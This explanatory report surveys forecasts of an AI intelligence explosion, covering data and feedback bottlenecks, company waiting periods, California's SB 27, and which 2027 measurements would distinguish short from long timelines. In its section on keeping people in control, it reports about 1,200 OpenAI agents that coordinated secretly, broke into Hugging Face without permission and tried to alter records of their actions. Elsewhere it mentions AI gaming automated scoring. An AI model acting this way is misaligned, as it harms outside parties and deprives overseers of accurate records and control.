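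Forethought accepts that the need for data will slow AI down but doubts that it will stop an intelligence explosion. Better software achieves the same ability with less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The amount of data therefore doesn't have to keep growing, though its quality must keep improving. Above human level, AI must produce its own examples, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then learning from the result. It can also practise on unsolved problems, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than finding the answer.

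AI understands the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and AI might fall below human level at using the new method. AI could write the material itself, but that would take time and computing power.

In Forethought's example, an explosion would otherwise take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. Without human examples, the first step might take six months and the second a month and a half. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step still takes only a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

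The example assumes the same penalty at both steps. If producing good examples made the first step 1.5 times as long but the second six times as long, each step would take six months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought expects equal penalties because neither step can draw on human examples. But AI also has to check its own work, and that could get harder as the work gets more advanced. Equal penalties are plausible in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often do the checking, but less plausible for deciding which research direction is promising.

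Some evidence suggests that a lack of data would have only a small effect on progress after full automation. In many areas, the data is already close to the quality that top experts can provide, and software progress may not have slowed there. Forethought is more worried about the period before full automation, because there are few records of people exercising good research taste. A lack of data could therefore mean that AI research needs people for longer, even if it matters less after full automation.

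### Whether AI could design its own practice

Learning from practice instead of examples requires somebody to design the practice. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this is why automated AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

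AI companies now train their models partly in environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. Reed reports that Mechanize, a company that builds environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one failure observed in a leading model. Reed concludes that AI gains abilities one at a time, in whatever it practises, and sees no reason for that to change when AI takes over the research. Reed admits that training may generalise better than this, but thinks AI companies would have shown convincing evidence by now if it did.

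If each environment takes an engineer a week to build, that would be a serious limit if people had to do the work, but much less so if AI could. Suppose superintelligence required 100,000 environments. One engineer would need about 2,000 years to build them, but 100,000 AI researchers working in parallel would finish in a week, even at human speed. GovAI thinks one company could run many times that number.

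Building environments is also part of AI research, so an AI that had taken over all of that research would already be building them for its own field. Forethought expects AI to write tests and marking schemes as well, and notes that an AI company can watch its AI do research and see exactly where it fails. These arguments are reasonable, but Forethought offers no new experiments to support them. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design environments, but add that people are only beginning to learn how to build better ones.

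Reed's stronger point is that an AI that scores business plans by its own criteria will learn to write plans that score well, whether or not they would make money. This already happens in programming, where AI-written code often passes automated tests but fails human review. Reed asks how an AI in a data centre could tell whether its successor had become better at winning elections, when only voters can decide that. In many markets, the information needed to score a plan doesn't exist until customers choose what to buy.

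Ord argues that even an AI with unlimited computing power might stop improving in fields where nothing can reliably score its answers.

Companies could ask people to do the scoring, but then AI progress would depend on people again. How much that matters depends on what they have to judge. If an expert can judge an answer in an hour, a thousand experts can provide 100,000 judgements in two and a half working weeks. But hiring more experts won't help if nobody can tell whether an answer was good until five years later.

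### A better way of learning

Forethought's main reply is that AI researchers only need to invent a way of learning that works as well as the human one, rather than teach their successor every job. Learning methods transfer well between tasks, even though trained models transfer badly. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the same method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The transformer handles language, images, sound and robot control. Human learning also transfers well, since people evolved to hunt on the savanna but can learn string theory.

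AI could develop a learning method on some computer tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as a video game, specialist accounting software or a badly designed government website. If the AI learned these quickly, it would probably learn many ordinary jobs quickly too.

These examples support part of the argument. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero doesn't show that a method can transfer to work where success is hard to judge. The transformer is better evidence, but researchers found out how widely it worked by trying it on real images and robots. Reed doubts that AI could tell which of two learning methods was better without a similarly varied set of real problems. AI companies do have some real problems to use, from their own work and from customers, so they would have some evidence for comparing methods.

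Even an AI that learns well would still need examples of the work people do. Forethought proposes that a thousand people in each job record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in that job. Some companies may refuse to take part because their knowledge gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to persuade many of them by paying high prices or by offering each one a model that only it can use. It guesses that AI could do most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

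AI could learn a lot from the recordings about how people work, but they wouldn't show how a decision turned out if its results took more than four months to appear. Someone who watched a thousand chief executives for four months would still not know which of their new acquisitions had succeeded. Old company records could supply some of the missing long-term results.

### Fields where results come slowly

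Management is one of several fields with this problem. In biology, a test on cells may take days, but a trial of an Alzheimer's drug takes years because the disease develops slowly. Adding patients makes the result more precise but doesn't make the disease develop faster. In engineering, simulations work well when people understand the physics and know how customers will use the product, but weapons are harder to simulate. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and doubts that AI could design a better drone from start to finish without getting advice from the front line or crashing prototypes.

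These delays matter for what AI can achieve. GovAI notes that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. The delays matter less for whether the AI counts as superintelligent. An AI can be a much better biologist than any person without having cured Alzheimer's, since the best human biologists haven't cured it. It has to make better decisions than they would from the same evidence, for example about which drug to test next.

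People learn to make such decisions from the few projects that fit into a career. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person and had read every published trial would have far more to learn from, although much of what experts know is unwritten. The definition of superintelligence also allows some gaps, because it requires AI to be much better than people at *virtually* all cognitive tasks. The test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI gives the system three months to prepare, so it can learn some jobs after deployment. Patel's forecast of AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030 is therefore possible even if many experiments stay slow.

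Superintelligence in every field would be much less likely to arrive soon after AI takes over AI research if AI had to learn good judgement in some fields from its own trials. Suppose it would still take ten years from that point at the old pace. AI research then becomes ten times faster, but half of the remaining path depends on experiments that don't speed up. The fast half shrinks from five years to six months, while the slow half still takes five years. The total wait is 5.5 years, instead of the one year it would be if everything sped up tenfold.

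| Share of the path that depends on slow experiments | Wait if AI research is 10 times faster | Wait if it is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.05 years |
| 90% | 9.1 years | 9.01 years |

Amdahl's law applies here too, with experiments in place of people as the limit. When half the path is slow, making AI research another ten times faster saves less than six months. Choosing experiments better would save much more. If AI needed half as many trials in a row, the wait in the main example would fall from 5.5 years to three.

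Nobody has measured the slow share for any field. If it is close to zero for mathematics but more than half for drug development, AI might far surpass the best mathematicians years before it far surpasses the best drug developers.

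## Human review and waiting periods kept on purpose

AI research may also need people because a company or a government requires it. For example, a safety team might have to approve each new model before other staff can use it, or a law might ban new models from doing research for their first three months.

A compulsory wait doesn't get shorter as AI improves, unlike a delay caused by a task that AI does badly. But whoever imposed the wait can drop it in a day, perhaps just when competitive pressure is greatest. Forecasters therefore have to predict what companies and governments will decide, as well as what AI will be able to do.

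These rules also apply only to those who accept them. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and waiting periods add three months to its path. If the rival doesn't wait, it reaches superintelligence first, only two months later than the leader would have without waiting. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody slows development substantially, so any such delay would be added to its dates.

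### What the companies have adopted

Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, announced two measures at the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research that aims to make future models more capable. Anthropic will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to make the model's behaviour more reliable. No incident prompted the delay.

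A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow the company more than either measure, depending on how many people move.

Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help build its successors. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The law is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

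OpenAI relies more on reviews, which have no fixed length. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model stays in a sealed-off environment during research. It must pass one review before staff can use it and another before customers can. The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

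Review before staff can use a model matters more to the timing of superintelligence than review before release. A model awaiting release brings in no revenue, but staff can already use it to help build the next one.

### How much a fixed wait adds

Suppose a company needs *c* days to develop each model, then has to wait *w* days before that model can help with the next. If no research happened during the wait, each cycle would become (*c* + *w*)/*c* times as long:

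| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.12× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 3.25× |
| 60 days | 1.23× | 2× | 2.5× | 5.5× |
| 30 days | 1.47× | 3× | 4× | 10× |
| 10 days | 2.4× | 7× | 10× | 28× |

The last column is based on *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

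A 14-day wait adds about 12% to a 120-day cycle but 47% to a 30-day one, and a 90-day wait makes the 30-day cycle four times as long. A rule that slows development only slightly today could therefore slow it a lot during a takeoff. However fast AI becomes, at most 26 generations of models can build on each other in a year with a 14-day wait, and at most four with a 90-day wait.

This limit holds only if the rule covers every improvement. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might still make a lot of progress through changes too small for either rule to cover.

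### Why the delay is usually smaller

In practice, research continues during a wait. The company still has its staff, its chips and its previous model, and loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If the new model would make research *g* times as fast as the old one does, then

time lost = *w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

If the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by just over two days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are seven days and 45. The delay would be nearly as long as the wait only if the new model made its predecessor almost useless by comparison. The AI Futures forecasters estimate that all AI together was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, so a single new model probably adds much less than a doubling today.

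Waiting periods would slow research even less if much of the recent speedup came from something other than AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's guess of 80%. Keeping the newest model out of research would not affect the rest of the speedup, so Tadepalli favours limits on research computing instead.

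Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's simulations say about Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposal:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, covering every improvement | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
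| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

In these simulations, a wait delays the first milestone by about its own length and the second by nearly twice that. Adding up the waits would give a longer delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that a takeoff would last six more generations of Claude. A full 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

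The training delay has such a small effect because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a run that starts six weeks late uses methods that are about 13% more efficient. If they improve two and a half times as fast, the gain is 37%. The late model could therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Waiting six weeks may well be a large commercial sacrifice, but the size of that sacrifice is a poor guide to how much the wait delays superintelligence.

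A company may also catch up after a temporary restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and progress can return to where it would have been. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, and may shorten it. It recommends restrictions that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. By this reasoning, a permanent waiting period is more useful than a single early delay, unless the security and safety work done during the delay proves valuable in itself.

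Limits on computing power could slow research sooner than waiting periods would. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap works immediately while the waiting period has more effect later.

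### Turning a wait into law

In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 8 December 2026. The bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. From April 2027, they would have to wait for some time after a new model's weights last changed before using it to automate frontier research. They could still train, test and sell the model, or use it for safety work, without waiting. The bill would also cap computing power, but it doesn't yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*.

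Tying the wait to the last change in weights is strict, since even a small update would restart the wait. But the bill exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below this threshold can probably beat the larger models of several months ago, so companies could do their research with small new models and hardly slow down. Companies could also let a start-up do research with their newest model, then benefit from the start-up's findings.

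Enforcement may also come too late. The bill doesn't require independent checks of how companies use their computing power until October 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is now May 2027, a month after the wait would begin. Kokotajlo's colleagues give median dates later in 2027.

Voluntary waits are also hard to verify. Lifland (2026) points out that a company could break almost any such rule on chips that nobody monitors, and proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors check regular reports of how each company uses its chips. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could perhaps check whether it keeps to the 14 days.

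### Keeping people in control

Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, and considers this bottleneck good and essential for human control. Narayanan thinks people don't need to oversee every task, as long as they have enough opportunities to check the overall process and companies invest in helping them understand it. Narayanan would rather regulate research that runs without people than limit computing power or try to define superintelligence in law.

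GovAI gives two reasons to worry about such research. People who no longer take part lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. An AI with aims of its own could also pass those aims on to the models it helps to build. In one incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on security tests and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Although nobody running the tests had asked them to, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

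A waiting period doesn't by itself keep people involved, because AI may do as much of the research as it can once the 14 days are over. The wait improves control only if people use the time to examine the model and are prepared to hold it back if they find something wrong. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block dangerous training or internal use. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

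Lifland also wants to go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano calls for a pause until security and alignment are much better. In September, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the details in November, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

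Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would miss out on its benefits. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it can't build AI safely. The main disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI's help. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful work will be enough.

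### Who would gain, and who would follow

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that would protect them from competition, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit for compulsory testing and audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It has less merit for waiting periods, at least in California's version, because they would apply only to the biggest spenders and leave smaller competitors free to use the newest models they could get.

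In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries instead that companies will restrain themselves too little. Karpf notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of AI companies with banking supervision, but Karpf points out that bank regulators are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. OpenAI also thinks that companies can't manage this alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading laboratories to act collectively and for governments to intervene.

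Even a law that binds every American company wouldn't apply to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can risk slowing down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could recover lost ground quickly. This advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

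According to Lifland and colleagues' August proposals, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China didn't slow down, the four-week delay from a 14-day wait would use up only a small part of that lead. The delay of 3.5 to 5 months from a 60- to 90-day wait could use up most of a six-month lead, but less than half of a 12-month one. A slowdown of many years would require China to slow down too.

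## What evidence would separate short timelines from long ones

In short timelines, AI takes over AI research within about two years and superintelligence follows soon after. In long timelines, tasks that need people, or other bottlenecks, delay superintelligence until well into the 2030s or later. Both allow for rapid AI progress in 2027, so much of that year's news will fit either one.

An observation helps decide between short and long timelines only if one view made it more likely than the other. Ideally, each side states its probability in advance, because people tend to believe afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

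### How far an observation should move someone

The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (probability on the short view / probability on the long view)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone puts the odds of the short view at 1 to 3, a 25% chance. The test is whether, by the end of 2027, AI at some company carries out whole research projects, from choosing the question to interpreting the results, as well as the staff do.

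| Observation | Probability on the short view | Probability on the long view | Chance of the short view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI carries out whole projects | 50% | 5% | 77% |
| It doesn't | 50% | 95% | 15% |
| AI solves another coding benchmark | 95% | 90% | 26% |
| A company reports that AI carries out whole projects, but such reports can be wrong | 60% | 24% | 45% |

In the top row, the observation is ten times likelier on the short view, so the odds in favor of that view rise from 1:3 to 10:3. The coding benchmark result hardly changes the odds because both sides expect it. The last row assumes a one in five chance that a company will report that AI can do this even if it can't. That cuts the strength of the evidence from 10 to 2.5, so it matters a lot whether outsiders can check a company's figures.

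A surprise on a coding benchmark can show that AI is improving quickly without being strong evidence about the remaining human tasks. Ajeya Cotra's mid-January 2026 forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative within weeks, as Cotra admitted in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But even Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, expects AI to take over every task that people can specify.

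### Tests that have already come in

The largest surprise so far is the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. It put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. The AI Futures Project said at the time that its timelines had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

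The forecasters have looked for the mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure. One of their leading candidates concerns AI coding just short of the Automated Coder, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and have reached no firm conclusion. However, the error runs counter to the correction in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which had lowered the speedups they expected before full coding automation.

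The miss is evidence against the model but not for the long view, because a forecaster with longer timelines would presumably have given the speedup an even lower probability. If that probability had been 0.4%, the result would favour the short view by up to ten to one, even though both forecasts were poor. No forecaster with longer timelines published a probability, so the real ratio is unknown. When everyone thought an event was very unlikely, it also becomes more plausible that the measurement is wrong or that something else caused the event.

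The result also addresses only half of the disagreement. Tadepalli points out that METR studied progress in automating AI research, not whether automated research leads to superintelligence. So the result isn't evidence against the view that AI will stall for lack of data from other fields.

Companies where AI writes nearly all the code still release software only moderately faster, which is some evidence for longer timelines. It counts against the view that writing code was the main limit on how fast software gets released. It is weaker evidence against the AI Futures forecasters, because their model already includes other bottlenecks.

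Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output is harder to interpret. A reader of Kwa's analysis, which took the rise as a sign of faster research, considered a strict bottleneck, where every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Suppose researchers split their time equally between the two. If coding then took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code adds little. Another reader's experience supports the second explanation. AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

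AI 2027 has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo put measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. But they estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November they thought this boost was ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew very suddenly during 2026, or at least one of the two estimates is very wrong.

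The AI 2027 scenario did worse at predicting the length of real research tasks that AI can do reliably. Naam compared projected task lengths at an 80% success rate with OpenAI's and Google's own figures. The benchmark extrapolations for the same models were 33 and 41 times too long, and AI 2027's projections were more than 110 times too long. The gap also widened between June and October.

This favours the long view, with two reservations that Naam also discusses. Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and some of the requests may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80% at any length.

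If AI's help with research now decides which company leads, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling away from their competitors. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's public models were far behind in the spring and had roughly caught up by November. This is only modest evidence against a strong feedback loop, because the gap between unreleased models may not have closed.

### What to measure in 2027

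Neither side has published predictions for most of the following measurements, so the two middle columns give what their arguments imply.

| Measurement | Short view | Long view | Latest reading | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, with growth in computing power removed | Roughly doubles again | Levels off near today's pace | About 2× before removing it. Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the increase | AI companies, and evaluators with access to their records |
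| Share of research that only people can do | The last tenth shrinks as fast as the rest | Falls quickly, then stalls | AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and plays little part in up to 10% | AI companies, with an outside check on the ratings |
| Output of a research team without AI, and without people | AI alone beats people alone | People alone still do better on whole projects | No trial. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest AI | AI companies, by experiment |
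| Open-ended research | Experts begin to find AI's own ideas useful | AI improves mainly where a computer can check the answer | METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed useful | Outside evaluators with expert judges |
| Inference efficiency, the work AI does per unit of computing power | Grows faster than research effort | Grows more slowly than research effort | About 2.5-fold a year, with sources ranging from 1.1 to 3.2 | AI companies directly, others from prices |
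| Transfer to fields with slow feedback | AI improves there without much new data | Each field waits for its own data | No direct measurement | Evaluators working with hospitals and other firms |

The pace of progress is the best known of these numbers, but we can't conclude much from it until companies say how much computing power their experiments use. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling that computing power relative to its usual trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI. If AI progress has doubled in speed, the labour uplift needed to explain it is 5.3 with computing power for experiments on trend, 3.0 at twice the trend, and 1.7 at four times the trend. Anthropic could rule out most of this range by disclosing its computing power for experiments.

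A steady decline in the share of research that needs people looks at first like a decline that will stall. Suppose people are still needed for half the work. In one future, that share halves every six months. In the other, people are always needed for 8% of the work, and only the other 42% halves every six months. After six months, the shares are 25% and 29%, too close to tell apart with rough ratings. After two years, they are 3% and 11%, and under Amdahl's law the maximum speedups are 32 and 9. Anthropic's overall percentage is weak evidence of which decline is happening. The company could provide better evidence by reporting separately on the categories where AI did least in August 2026.

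The most direct way to test whether people are still needed is to compare results with and without them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomised trials in which people alone, AI alone and the two together do the same research tasks. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, but what they add depends on how they work with the AI. If they only review its work and the results still improve, their supervision is useful. Such trials are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled the people are. Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide a cheaper but imperfect version, if safety researchers use a new model while capabilities researchers work without it.

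Until someone runs these trials, surveys can measure what people would trade for better AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports median answers of 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, both of which imply a labour uplift of about 1.3. By the same arithmetic, a company with an uplift of 7 would rather lose 98% of its researchers than the newest AI.

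Questions of this kind are harder to answer carelessly than "how many times faster are you?" Tadepalli suspects that people who report being 12 times as productive wouldn't say they were 1,100% more productive. But GPT-5.2 already helps researchers, so the 1.3 figure measures the gain over an older AI. The gain over having no AI must be larger.

The clearest recent evidence comes from open-ended research. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit long timelines, but short timelines could still be right even if AI lacked these skills in November 2026. AI would have to gain them, or manage without them, during 2027. A result of zero gives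 no trend to extrapolate, so the next few results will be much more informative.

AI is still uneven at more ordinary research tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI found its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They do best at checking on training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

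How well a model's skills transfer to other fields is the most important measurement for superintelligence itself, and the least developed. Drug trials can take years, but many are due to report in any given year, so evaluators could ask AI and experts to predict the outcomes and compare their accuracy. If each new model predicted better without training on more medical data, that would favour short timelines. This test would cover only judgement about trials that people designed, which is one part of being a good biologist.

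### Why the cost of running AI matters most in one model

Tadepalli's model offers a way to rank some of these measurements. In 49% of its simulations, progress keeps accelerating through software alone, so the outcome is about as uncertain as a coin toss. Tadepalli then calculated how much knowing one input exactly would reduce that uncertainty on average.

| Input that researchers learn | Uncertainty removed |
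|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| How much of the work is in very long tasks | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of time horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | About 0% |
| Every input except efficiency, all at once | 24% |

Uncertainty here means the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a yes. When *p* is 49%, the variance is 0.25. Reducing it by 45% leaves about 0.14, the same variance as when one answer has an 84% chance. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

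Efficiency matters this much because its growth rate is poorly known and close to the threshold. Tadepalli allows for growth of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and the baseline threshold is about 2.4-fold, the rate at which research staff grew. AI's ability to take over new tasks exceeds its own threshold in 85% of simulations, so learning more about it rarely changes the answer.

That ranking depends on an assumption the simulations hold fixed while varying the inputs, that each doubling of AI's time horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. If the last tasks are much harder to automate, the elasticity of substitution and the size of the human share could matter far more than the table suggests. The ranking also concerns whether progress keeps accelerating, not when superintelligence arrives.

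Current estimates of efficiency are weak because the main one relies on the prices of a few open models over a short period. A company could make a much better estimate by recording each quarter how much computing power its AI needs to do a fixed set of research tasks to the same standard. Chan and colleagues recommend publishing efficiency gains for both training and running models.

Efficiency gains would still need to be compared with the effort behind them. If efficiency rose fourfold in a year while research effort, including AI's, rose tenfold, efficiency returns would be only 0.6, and progress would slow once the extra effort stopped growing. OpenAI's results on inference code also suggest that AI may still be poor at some of the work that Tadepalli's model depends on most, since writing that code is part of making AI cheaper to run.

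### What companies would have to report

Most of this information exists only inside AI companies. GovAI finds that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' own use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. It recommends that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write the proposal.

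The reports would serve three purposes. To help judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, companies would report how far computing power, data, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks limit them. They would also report how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. To detect the start of an explosion, they would track AI's share of research contributions and how quickly algorithms improve. To show whether people are still in control, they would describe where AI takes part in important decisions, how staff supervise it and what has gone wrong.

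Data on how research spending is divided would do the most to settle the present dispute. It would show whether Anthropic sped up because of work done by AI or because it ran more experiments. Researchers also need this data to estimate the returns to research effort.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements and suggest who should collect them. Companies could easily start with the number of researchers, how they use their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. A rise in that share might mean that AI is replacing staff, but it could also mean that the company is training larger models, so it is most useful alongside the other measurements. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would take more work and raise privacy concerns. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the uses of computing power from public sources.

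Companies could give commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined across the industry. But combined figures would hide the case that matters most for short timelines, in which one company automates its research well before the others.

Companies now choose what to reveal. In its November report, OpenAI covers how its researchers divide their time, what its agents cost relative to staff, how many experiments it runs and how its models score on a capability index. It had warned in its September report that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of activity. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's report irresponsible and wants companies to compete on openness, while Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

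Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is a serious one for anyone worried about the speed of AI progress. But it applies much more to research methods than to figures such as the growth in computing power for experiments. Reports would also have to be frequent, because AI's role in research can change a lot within a few months.
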